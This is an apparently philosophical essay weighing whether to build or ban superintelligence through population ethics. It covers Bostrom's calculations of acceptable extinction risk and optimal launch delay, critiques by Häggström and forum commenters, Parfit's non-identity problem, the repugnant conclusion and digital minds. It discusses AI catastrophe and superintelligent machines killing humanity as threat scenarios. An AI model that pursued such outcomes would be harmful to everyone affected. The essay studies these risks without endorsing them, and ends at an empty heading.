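Suppose superintelligence would go well. 10 billion future people would live at level 90 if the society builds it, and 10 billion different people would live at level 70 if the society bans it. One man born under the ban dies of cancer in 2300, at age 50. Superintelligence would have led to a cure long before he was born, so he may feel that the people who banned it took 30 years of life from him. But he would never have been born if they had built it, and his life was worth living, so the ban was not worse for him. He has no more of a complaint than the woman born in 2250.

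According to the person-affecting principle, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Parfit points out that in the further future there are many cases in which nobody would exist in more than one of the possible outcomes. The principle then implies that none of these outcomes can be worse than any other. A society choosing between lives at 40, 70 and 90 for three different populations would have no reason, as far as those people were concerned, to prefer 90. Heyd accepts the equivalent claim about a single child, whose interests give us no reason either to create it or not to.

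So a company could not use the argument to dismiss worries about later generations and then promise those generations a cure for cancer. If people born long after a ban cannot complain that they lack the cure, their need for it cannot be a reason to build superintelligence. Campaigners for a ban would likewise have to stop claiming that we owe it to distant generations to spare them a worse life under superintelligence.

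Boonin's exception for lives not worth living does not favour either side in principle, because a ban on superintelligence could also lead to such lives if it left people with agonising diseases that superintelligence would have cured.

People who would exist whatever is decided can still complain about either choice. Someone aged 30 at the time might die in a catastrophe that a ban would have prevented, or of a disease that superintelligence would have cured. If only complaints like these count, the decision depends on how these risks compare for people alive now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate this.

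## What would follow if only people now alive counted?

If only people now alive counted, it could make sense to build superintelligence even at a high risk of killing everyone. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) reaches this result by comparing our life expectancy with and without superintelligence. Everyone alive today will die anyway, most of us within a few decades, and about 170,000 people die every day. Superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill us and stop us ageing, so Bostrom likens building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

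The paper's new calculation leaves out everyone who could live in the future. This surprised many readers, because Bostrom had earlier argued for preventing human extinction largely by pointing to the vast number of such people.

### The simplest calculation

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. This is a fair approximation, since global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He then supposes that superintelligence would lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 per cent a year, or 1 in 1,400. Someone whose risk stayed at that level would live another 1,400 years on average.

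Suppose we must either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it, and that launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching raises our life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

1 − x > 40 / 1,400, which is about 0.029

x < 0.971

So launching raises life expectancy at any risk below about 97 per cent. At a risk of 90 per cent, people would live for another 140 years on average, although nine times out of ten they would all die immediately.

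The threshold depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, launching would help only if the risk were below 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. Bostrom has since said that he chose 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

The general formula also allows for life getting better. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. When the yearly risk is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so launching is better if:

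x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

| Quality of life after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk, 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk, 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

### How long to wait

A society could also wait while researchers made superintelligence safer, but people would go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom's next model assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If that share is 10 per cent and the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year's work lowers the risk by 5 percentage points while 2.5 per cent of people die, so waiting is clearly worthwhile.

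As the risk falls, each further year of waiting reduces it by less. When the risk reaches about 19 per cent, another year lowers it by only about 2 percentage points. The 2.5 per cent of people who die that year each lose an 81 per cent chance of a very long life, and averaged over everyone, that loss is about as large as the gain from the lower risk. From then on, waiting lowers life expectancy.

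The table shows the best delay for different starting risks.

| Share of risk removed each year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The best delay is short when safety work is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. It can also be short when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety work makes slow but useful progress.

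Many people care less about benefits that are further away. If we discount each future year by 3 per cent, centuries of extra life are worth much less to us now, and waiting longer becomes better. With a 50 per cent risk and 10 per cent safety progress, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. With the same risk and no safety progress, the best choice changes from launching immediately to never launching.

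Bostrom then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which reduces the delay from 11.3 years to 6.7. He also assumes that extra years matter less to people who already have many, which raises it to 8.4 years. The risk at launch would still be about 21 per cent.

Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety researchers would learn fastest once they had a finished system to study. In one scenario, superintelligence is ten years away and the risk starts at 50 per cent. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists. If society could also speed up development, it would do best to have the system immediately and launch it after the same pause, 8.7 years before it would otherwise have been ready. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

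These delays are probably too short, even for people now alive. The basic model gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, so 22 per cent would die within ten years. The real figure is only about 7 per cent, because most people are still far from old age. With realistic death rates, the best delay in the case with a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent safety progress rises from eight months to about ten years. Bostrom also says that people who are old or ill have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and healthy.

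Other medical advances would further reduce what people now alive lose by waiting. Bostrom suggests that if we learned that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might be best to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of us could expect to be alive to benefit. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap in a paper about timing.

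### Existing people and the person-affecting principle

Bostrom doesn't claim that only existing people matter. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, he commented that he would not defend that view as the correct one. He leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, and he writes that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. For example, a badly designed pause could push development into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban.

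He calls the stance "person-affecting", but it is narrower than the person-affecting principle, which also covers some people who are not yet born.

| Group | Counting only existing people | Person-affecting principle |
|---|---|---|
| People alive at the time of the decision | Their interests count | Their interests count |
| Future people who will exist whatever society decides | Their interests don't count | Their interests count |
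| Future people whose lives would not be worth living | Their interests don't count | The choice can be bad for them |
| Identity-dependent people with lives worth living | Their interests don't count | The choice is not bad for them |

If only people now alive counted, the risk to a child born next year would be no reason to pick up broken glass in a wood. Under the person-affecting principle, it is a reason if the child will exist anyway. But few future people would exist regardless of a decision about superintelligence, because news of the decision would soon change who is conceived.

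Lives not worth living make a much bigger difference. Suppose everyone now alive gets 1,400 good years, but 10 billion people born later have lives not worth living, at a welfare level of −20. Bostrom's calculation gives the same result as if those 10 billion people had never existed. But on the person-affecting principle, their suffering can count against building superintelligence, unless we agree with Heyd that existence can never be bad for the person created. So we can accept the non-identity argument without accepting Bostrom's calculation as a guide to what we should do.

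The calculation also leaves out fates worse than death for people now alive. Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised the possibility of permanent servitude under whoever controlled the technology. If a failed launch gave us 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest calculation would fall from 97 per cent to about 49 per cent.

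### Would living people want this?

Even if only living people count, they may want things besides a long life. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström argues that most people would reject Bostrom's gamble outright. He predicts that an average person, if asked, would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000.

This is a guess, and people might refuse because they don't believe the offer. But if Häggström is even roughly right, Bostrom's adjustment for the declining value of extra years is far too small to explain their refusal. In the simplest calculation, it lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97 per cent to about 93 per cent. People do accept a 1 per cent risk of death in surgery for much smaller gains. A more natural explanation is that this operation could kill everyone, whereas a patient who dies in surgery leaves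 behind a family and a world that carries on.

Bostrom considers people's concern for their families. A grandmother might want to delay superintelligence for the sake of her grandchildren, who have plenty of time to wait, but they might want to hurry it for her sake, so he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this covers only relatives who are already alive, while he also cares about future generations. We may worry that humanity will die out before our descendants are born, and this concern does not cancel out in the same way because they aren't alive to worry about us.

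Even a little concern for future generations changes the results. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt the basic model and supposed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy to protect those generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the optimal delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Average remaining life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which modelled the same trade-off earlier, also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept bigger risks than would make sense for humanity as a whole.

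Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom chose to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for a later paper that may come too late. Häggström holds him responsible for that choice, even though Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. He also criticises Bostrom for ignoring whether the world's population would consent.

Bostrom does not seem to have answered Häggström directly, but he has answered similar criticism from Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Bostrom says that this stance could be one part of a more plausible moral view, and that studying each part separately helps. On the patient's wishes, he replies that calculating the risks of an operation does not settle who should decide whether to have it. Kulveit also expects people to quote the paper as a general argument for speeding up AI, and Bostrom concedes that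 this is plausible.

Studying one moral consideration at a time is a good way to do philosophy, but the paper doesn't always keep to it. Its conclusion describes surgery as the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that this holds only if we set future generations aside. If they matter too, the patient is risking other people's lives as well as their own.

### Killing 97 per cent of people

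Another commenter on the forum gave a more disturbing version of the gamble, in which we could give 3 per cent of people another 1,400 years by killing the other 97 per cent. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. The average is 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have left now. By the simplest calculation, this is an improvement.

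Almost everyone would find this deal monstrous, but the commenter argues that Bostrom's gamble is worse if we care at all about future generations. About 250 million people survive the deal and can have children, whereas the gamble has a 97 per cent chance of leaving no survivors.

Bostrom replies that he never said a 97 per cent risk was acceptable. The simplest calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise, and his later models include more factors. He also suggests two moral differences between the cases. Killing people chosen by lottery may be worse than allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. A lottery also gives everyone an equal chance but produces extremely unequal outcomes, which some people think is bad in itself.

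The first part of this reply is fair, but the later models still imply accepting risks that most people would find shocking. The commenter calculates that with a 50 per cent risk and 5 per cent safety progress, the best time to launch under Bostrom's basic timing model comes while the risk is still 32 per cent. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die may help defend a government that decides not to ban superintelligence. It does less to defend a company that launches a system it knows might kill everyone, because the company would be causing those deaths itself. The point about equality is stranger, since Bostrom's gamble leads to more equal outcomes than the lottery only because everyone dies if it fails.

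### In defence of counting living people

Some commenters defended Bostrom's approach. One argued that most people already care far more about themselves and their living relatives than about distant generations. The commenter cited falling birth rates, politicians' focus on current voters, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked a simple question about human extinction did not rate it as uniquely bad. Bostrom similarly argues that governments act more as if they served their current citizens than as if they served all possible future people equally.

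Others stressed how much harm delay could do. If a government holds back a technology that would have cured someone's cancer, that person dies, and the government's concern for people who might live in a million years is little comfort. This is a real drawback of a ban, and campaigners who discuss only the risks of superintelligence leave it out.

Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, compared Bostrom's stance to that of a sociopath who would kill anyone to stay alive. This is unfair, because the calculation gives equal weight to the life expectancy of more than 8 billion people, most of them strangers to whoever makes the decision. One defender pointed out that people who devote their lives to helping others can sincerely hold person-affecting views, since it isn't obvious that altruism requires us to create more happy people while existing people are suffering.

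But these defences show that living people matter a great deal, and perhaps more than future people, not that future people don't matter at all. Someone can care less about distant generations and still make a modest sacrifice for them, and in the commenter's version of the model a modest sacrifice was enough to delay the launch by a decade.

Habryka makes a better objection by imagining earlier generations reasoning in the same way. Suppose that everyone alive in the year 1300 had 40 years left, and that someone offered them a 10 per cent chance of living for another 1,400 years and a 90 per cent chance of immediate extinction. Accepting would have raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 140. If only existing people count, they should have accepted, and the probable loss of everyone born since would not have counted against accepting.

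## Can an outcome be worse without being worse for anyone?

If the people of 1300 had taken that gamble and lost, nobody born since would have existed to object. Most of us would still say that things had gone much worse. An impersonal view can explain why, because it ranks outcomes by the lives they contain, regardless of who lives them. It can also explain why Wait is better than Build. But impersonal views disagree when the number of people varies, and some support building superintelligence.

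### Worse lives for the same number of people

Parfit proposes the Same Number Quality Claim, or Q, for Same Number Choices in *Reasons and Persons*. Under Q, if two outcomes would contain equally many people, the one whose people have the lower quality of life is worse. Build leads to 10 billion people at level 40 and Wait leads to 10 billion at level 70, so Build is worse under Q. Q does not require that anyone be worse off than they would otherwise have been.

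If it is better in 2026 for society to wait, it must still be true in 2250 that waiting would have been better. The woman born in that year would have to accept the uncomfortable conclusion that it would have been better if other people had lived instead of her and everyone she knows. Parfit thinks he could accept the equivalent claim if he were the 14-year-old girl's child. That claim implies only that a child born later would probably have had a better life, not that his existence is bad or that his mother ought to regret having him.

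We can use Q to judge which outcome is worse, but not whether the difference matters less because nobody is worse off. Parfit thinks it matters just as much, which he calls the No-Difference View. Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, quotes the philosopher Tim Mulgan's version, on which our moral deliberations should not change if we believe that a choice affects the same people either way and then discover that it affects who will exist. On this view, Build would be as bad as if the same 10 billion people had each dropped from 70 to 40.

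Parfit's main example is a choice between two medical programmes when there is money for only one. One programme tests pregnant women for a condition that would give their child a disability, and treats those who have it. The other tests women before they conceive. It looks for an untreatable condition that would cause the same disability but always disappears within two months, and advises women who have it to wait. With either programme, 1,000 more children a year would be born without the disability. The pregnancy programme would prevent the disability in children who were going to exist anyway, whereas the other would lead to different children being born.

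Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile. If the pregnancy programme is cancelled, 1,000 children a year will have a disability that treatment could have prevented, but they will be no worse off than the 1,000 disabled children who would be born if the other programme were cancelled. He stipulates that they never learn about the missed treatment, so it cannot upset them. This is a good argument if we should compare the two groups. Someone who accepts the person-affecting principle will say that we should compare each child with how that child would otherwise have been, and only the children who missed the treatment are worse off by that comparison.

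Many people take a middle position, which Parfit calls the Two-Tier View. They think lowering the quality of future lives is bad even if nobody is worse off, but less bad than making particular people worse off by the same amount. Participants in the Zika survey faced a choice much like the one between the medical programmes, and they leaned slightly towards protecting children who would be born anyway.

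In his 2017 paper, Parfit argues that the Two-Tier View leads in a circle. Suppose three possible outcomes differ only in how long people live.

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lives to 60 | lives to 80 | never exists |
| B | lives to 80 | never exists | lives to 60 |
| C | never exists | lives to 60 | lives to 80 |

Moving from A to B gives Tom another 20 years. It also replaces Dick, who would live to 80, with Harry, who would live to 60, but on the Two-Tier View this counts for less because neither is worse off than he would otherwise have been. So B is better than A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B because Harry gains 20 years, and A is better than C because Dick does. Each outcome is worse than one of the others, although all three contain one life of 80 years and one of 60.

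A defender of the Two-Tier View can fall back on claims about what we ought to do, rather than about which outcome is better. Parfit finds this fairly plausible. If a man of 70 is about to die, perhaps we ought to give him one more year, even if we could instead ensure that a future person who lives to 80 exists in place of a different person who would live to 60. But Parfit warns that if every generation puts itself first in this way, the quality of life could keep falling until, together, they "wreck the Earth".

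### More people with worse lives

Q does not apply when the two populations differ in size. Parfit thinks we can usually ignore our effects on how many people will live, because we cannot predict whether a given act will raise or lower the number. Ignoring those effects is harder to justify for superintelligence, which might lead to extinction or to an enormous population of digital minds.

Suppose that Build now leads to 100 billion people at level 10, while Wait still leads to 10 billion at level 70. Three common views rank these outcomes as follows.

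| View | What it measures | Build | Wait | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | The sum of everyone's levels | 1,000 billion | 700 billion | Build |
| Average | The sum divided by the number of people | 10 | 70 | Wait |
| Critical level of 5 | The sum after subtracting 5 from each person's level | 500 billion | 650 billion | Wait |

On the total view, Build has ten times as many people, which more than makes up for their lives being one-seventh as good. On a critical-level view, an extra life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above a certain level, here 5. Each person under Build therefore adds 5 and each person under Wait adds 65, which makes Wait better. Build would be better if the level were below about 3.3, or if the level stayed at 5 but Build led to more than 130 billion people.

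All three views agree about the original example, where Build and Wait lead to the same number of people, so we can accept Q without choosing among the views. But we do have to choose among them when a decision could change the size of the population by a factor of ten or reduce it to zero.

### The repugnant and sadistic conclusions

If everyone under Build were instead at level 1, their lives would be barely worth living. On the total view, 100 billion such people would be worse than 10 billion at level 70, but 701 billion would be better. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. In his original wording, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

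Rejecting the total view is not enough to escape this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out another route, which we can follow with numbers:

1. Start with 10 billion people at level 70.
2. Add 10 billion more at level 40, without affecting anyone else. It is hard to see how adding lives worth living could make things worse.
3. Replace this population with 20 billion people at level 56. The average rises from 55 to 56 and everyone is now equal, so this seems better.
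4. If so, 20 billion people at 56 are better than the 10 billion at 70 we started with.

Repeating these steps eventually leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Someone who wants to avoid this conclusion must say which step is wrong, or deny that we can always compare populations of different sizes.

The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it implies that one person at level 71 would be better than 10 billion at level 70. Some exchange of quality for quantity seems reasonable. As *Population Ethics* points out, almost everyone would prefer our world of about 8 billion people to a world with one person slightly better off than our average.

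Both the average view and the critical-level view also imply the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than to add people whose lives are worth living. Suppose we could add either 100 billion people at level 1 or 10 billion people at level −20, whose lives are not worth living, to the 10 billion people at level 70 under Wait. Both views favor adding the people at −20. With a critical level of 5, adding them lowers the total by 250 billion, while adding the people at level 1 lowers it by 400 billion. The average falls to 25 if we add the people at −20, but to about 7 if we add those at level 1.

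*The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two ‘Despotic’ Conclusions in Population Ethics* argues that this problem may be less serious for critical-level views than it appears. It is still a strange result for anyone who worries that superintelligence might cause suffering.

### Parfit's last proposal

Parfit gave the name Theory X to the principle that would settle such cases, but he never published a complete version. His last paper on the subject is an unfinished draft he submitted on 1 January 2017, the day before he died. In it he says he had made a "bad mistake" by treating the non-identity problem as a reason to adopt impersonal principles.

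Parfit now argues that causing someone to exist can be good for them even though never existing would not have been worse. Suppose Sam will have 50 years of suffering if we cause him to exist. We can say this life would be bad for Sam without claiming that he would have been better off in some other condition. If a terrible life can be bad for someone without such a comparison, a happy life can be good for someone in the same way. Parfit calls this an existential benefit.

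One outcome can then be worse than another because it is less good for people. Life at level 40 is good for the people who exist under Build, but life at level 70 would have been a greater good for the different people who would have existed under Wait. This view keeps the idea that morality is about what is good or bad for people, but it gives up the person-affecting principle because it also counts what we could have done for people who never exist.

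Parfit proposes the Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle to compare populations of different sizes. Under this principle, an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. He compares 1 million people at wellbeing level 1,000 with 100 billion at level 1. The larger population has 100 times the total benefit, but each person in the smaller population benefits 1,000 times as much. He thinks the benefit to each person matters more here, so the smaller population is better.

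The same reasoning probably favours Wait over Build with 100 billion people. Build provides about 1.4 times as much total benefit, but Wait provides seven times as much per person. Parfit finds it harder to choose between a population at level 100 and one twice as large at level 75, and he gives no formula for weighing total benefit against benefit per person.

Without such a formula, the principle may not prevent the Repugnant Conclusion. If we make the population at level 1 a thousand times larger, its total benefit is 100,000 times that of the smaller population, while each person still gets one-thousandth as much. Parfit admits that he may also need to claim that no increase in the total can make up for a great loss in quality. Masny (2019) argues in *On Parfit’s Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle* that even the best version of the principle leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, though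 it makes that conclusion easier to justify.

### Safety before speed

The best-known impersonal argument about advanced technology is about settling space. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many potential lives we lose by delaying it. Our local supercluster of galaxies has roughly 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, we would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, we would lose about 10²⁹ per second.

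Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk that we never settle space matters more than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas we could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. If the future could last a billion years, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 10 million years, which is 1 per cent of that time. He also observed that people who care mainly about those now alive would have more reason to hurry, a point he worked out in detail much later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

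This is a strong argument for a temporary ban if the extra time makes superintelligence safer. It is a much weaker argument for a permanent ban like the one the American bill proposes. Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically limits our potential as an existential risk, even if humanity survives. If we needed superintelligence to settle other galaxies, a ban that nobody ever lifted could be almost as bad as extinction.

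The argument also leaves open who should enjoy this future. If superintelligent machines killed us and went on to have wonderful lives across the galaxy, the total view might rank that outcome above one in which humanity survived on Earth. Most people, including most campaigners against superintelligence, would be horrified by this.

### Digital minds

Digital minds, meaning machines with experiences or interests that matter morally, could make such a future far more populous. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains why these minds might get much more welfare than humans from the same resources. Software is quick to copy, and running a digital mind could eventually cost far less than supporting a human body. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than we do, and so experience many years of life in one calendar year.

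It could perhaps feel more intense pleasure too. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our greatest pleasures, and engineers would not have to copy that imbalance.

On views that value creating good lives, failing to create digital minds could be an existential catastrophe. In the original example, total wellbeing is 400 billion under Build and 700 billion under Wait. Suppose Build also leads to a trillion digital minds at wellbeing level 1. Its total rises to 1,400 billion, so the total view now ranks it above Wait. On a critical-level view with the level set at 5, each of these minds lowers the value of the outcome by 4, which makes Build far worse than before. Average wellbeing under Build also falls, from 40 to about 1.4.

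We might also hesitate because the same technology could create minds that suffer intensely, and because companies might routinely delete old minds to make room for newer versions. Simple utilitarianism would also require us, once happy digital minds existed, to give them all our resources and let humanity die out if we were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. This is almost ideal on the total view, and humans could still be very rich if digital minds made the economy large enough.

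If only effects on particular people matter, harm to existing humans is a reason not to create digital minds. But Shulman and Bostrom note that this reason presumably disappears if the humans who would lose out belong to a later generation, since different humans would have existed otherwise. They think most people would reject a view this strict. Even if we want a future full of digital minds, that doesn't mean we should build superintelligence now, because a society that waits could still create them later.

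### Adding future generations to the calculation

The calculation that allowed a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone compared 1,400 years of life with 40 for each living person. We can add future generations to it. Let F be the number of life-years that future people will have if humanity survives, divided by the number of people now alive. Suppose for now that F is the same with or without superintelligence, and that x is the probability that a launch kills everyone. Launching leads to more expected years of life if:

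(1 − x) × (1,400 + F) > 40 + F

x < 1,360 / (1,400 + F)

| F, in years per living person | How long 10 billion people at a time would take to live them | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 97.1% |
| 1,000 | 830 years | 56.7% |
| 10,000 | 8,300 years | 11.9% |
| 100,000 | 83,000 years | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 830,000 years | 0.14% |

This is only an illustration, since nobody knows the value of F, but it shows how much Bostrom's result depends on leaving future people out. If F is a million, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 1 in 740, and F would be far greater than a million if humanity settled other galaxies.

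So far, the calculation assumes that humanity is certain to survive without superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* stresses that we would still face other existential risks, which may grow as other powerful technologies develop. Let y be the probability that one of these destroys humanity's future if we never launch. To keep things simple, suppose that the disaster happens after everyone now alive has died, and that a successful launch would prevent it. The highest acceptable risk is then:

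(1,360 + y × F) / (1,400 + F)

If F is a million and y is 10 per cent, the highest acceptable risk is 10.1 per cent. When F is this large, the extra years for people now alive hardly matter, and launching is worthwhile roughly when it is less dangerous than never launching. But this assumes that superintelligence removes the risk of never launching. If a 10 per cent risk remained even after a successful launch, the highest acceptable risk would fall back to 0.15 per cent.

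The result also changes if superintelligence affects the size or quality of the future. If it doubled F from 1 million to 2 million, perhaps by making digital minds possible, a risk of up to 50 per cent would be acceptable even if there were no other dangers. But if F stayed at 1 million and those years were only four-sevenths as good, as in the original Build or Wait, launching would be worse even if it carried no risk.

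All these figures compare launching now with never launching. If we can wait, another year's delay is worthwhile if safety work reduces the risk by more than a year of exposure to other dangers adds. In the earlier case, where the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay was eight months, counting only living people. If we instead want the best chance that humanity survives, the best delay depends on the risk of extinction from other dangers. If that risk is 0.1 per cent a year, we should wait about 29 years, until the risk from launching is just under 1 per cent. If it is 1 per cent a year, we should wait about eight years, and the risk from launching will still be almost 9 per cent. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder was similarly surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble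 for humanity.

### Does a better outcome create a duty?

Even if waiting would be better, we don't necessarily have to wait. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that when enough value is at stake, we should do what is best, because our ordinary rights and personal interests become insignificant by comparison. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen calls this the Stakes Principle and argues that it is false.

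His main counterexample comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. We can rescue him only by interrupting a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think we ought to rescue him no matter how many viewers this would annoy.

The case tests the principle only if rescuing Jones is not also the better outcome. Mogensen argues that it isn't. He says it would be better to relieve a much larger group of people from slightly milder pain than to rescue Jones, and better still to relieve an even larger group from pain that is milder again. Repeating this step eventually leads to a huge audience whose only problem is an interrupted football match. If each step is an improvement, sparing the audience is better than rescuing Jones, even though we ought to rescue him. But similar steps lead to the Repugnant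 Conclusion, so anyone who thinks that no number of barely worthwhile lives can outweigh very good ones has a reason to resist this argument too.

Mogensen then discusses the non-identity problem through the case of Hiroko, who faces much the same choice as Boonin's Wilma. She can have a blind child now or a different, sighted child in a year. He accepts that waiting would be better and that she has a moral reason to wait. But he doubts that she is obliged to wait, partly because of Boonin's argument from the two easier choices, each between having a child and having none.

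Far more is at stake for humanity than for Hiroko, but Mogensen does not think this helps. If Hiroko faced the same choice repeatedly, she would presumably be allowed to make the same decision every time, and the combined loss could be as large as we like. That presumption is doubtful, because being allowed to ignore any particular charity appeal doesn't mean you may ignore every appeal for the rest of your life.

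His other argument is more persuasive. We readily say that Hiroko should wait if her child would otherwise be blind, but few people think she must wait in order to have a child with superhuman senses. If future people will be richer and healthier than us, choosing the better population may resemble having the child with superhuman senses. The case for a duty would then be weakest when people under Build would live well by our standards, even if others could have lived better.

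Mogensen explains how a reason can fail to create a duty by distinguishing its power to justify an act from its power to require one. You may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch to save a life at great risk to yourself. You may also stay home and play video games instead of taking that risk. But you may not break the promise just to play video games. The chance to save a life can justify breaking the promise, but it does not require you to risk your own life. He suggests that the goodness of a future person's life may likewise justify creating that person without requiring it, while a life not worth living can give us a duty not to create it.

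On this view, a society would not have to choose Wait over Build, but it would have to take seriously the risk of creating people at level −20. A government could also cite the good lives of future people to justify a ban that delayed cures for patients alive today, although it would not have to impose one. But a company could likewise cite the happy digital minds it hoped to create. Whether that would justify endangering people alive today depends on their rights, which the distinction does not settle.

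The view is hardest to believe when waiting requires no sacrifice from anyone. A society that chose lives at level 40 over lives at level 70 for no reason would seem to have done wrong, as Parfit's reply to Boonin implies. Yet nobody could complain of being wronged on the grounds this section has considered, because the people who would have lived at level 70 never exist and the people at level 40 have lives that are good for them.

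Parfit grants some appeal to the idea that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone. He replies that morality involves more than avoiding complaints, because we can also give people reasons to be grateful. If we waited, those who lived at level 70 would have such a reason.

But a reason based on how good the whole outcome is can disappear when we add other people to the outcome. In the original example, the total view opposes Build. If we add the trillion digital minds at level 1, the total view supports Build, even though life is no better for the woman born in 2250. If she had a complaint of her own, the digital minds' happiness would not be enough to answer it.

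## Can a person be harmed without being made worse off?

The woman born in 2250 would have a complaint of her own if the decision to build superintelligence had harmed her. Several philosophers think a decision can harm someone who would not have existed without it, because they deny that harming people requires making them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

### Comparative harm

On the comparative account, an act harms a person if:

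their level with the act < their level without the act

The size of the harm is the difference between a person's level after the act and the level they would have had without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* also describes a version that uses their level before the act as the baseline. Neither version can apply to the people at level 40 under Build, because they had no level before the decision and would have had none without it.

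The comparative account fits most everyday judgements, but it has trouble even with acts that don't affect who will exist. Suppose one killer poisons a man a minute before another would have shot him. The poisoner shortens his life by only a minute, so on the comparative account he harms the man very little, which seems wrong. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) lists such cases and the non-identity problem among five serious objections to the account.

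### Harm as a bad state

In an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shiffrin thinks the blow harms you even though the gold more than makes up for it. *A Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem* (Gardner 2015) reports Shiffrin's suggestion that a state is a harm when it conflicts with a person's will. The situation of the woman in 2250 might well meet this test, since she wants her country run differently and can do nothing about it. The same situation might not be a harm to neighbours who had grown up content to leave everything to AI systems.

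In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2004) argues that an act harms a person if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if they would not have existed without it. She compares these conditions with life in a healthy body with a normal lifespan, which is better than all of them. On this view, a surgeon who removes a swollen appendix harms the patient by cutting them open, but the operation is permissible because without it the patient would suffer worse pain and soon die.

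Harman's main case is a lax policy on radioactive waste. It would save people today some inconvenience but cause burns, deformities and early deaths from cancer among people who would not otherwise have existed. Harman accepts that the good things in the victims' lives count in the policy's favour. But under a stricter policy, different people would enjoy roughly the same good things without the injuries. The benefits therefore cancel out, leaving the serious harm to be weighed against the inconvenience avoided.

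We can't tell from the levels in Build or Wait whether Build harms anyone in this way. People might live at 40 because they are in chronic pain, or because they are healthy and bored. Harman also counts trauma and deep emotional problems as harms, but the woman in 2250 has none of these and gets good medical care. But the man who dies of cancer at 50 under a ban suffers an early death. If we treat the ban as a cause of his death, then on Harman's account he has a complaint against the ban, while the woman has none against superintelligence.

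### A minimum level

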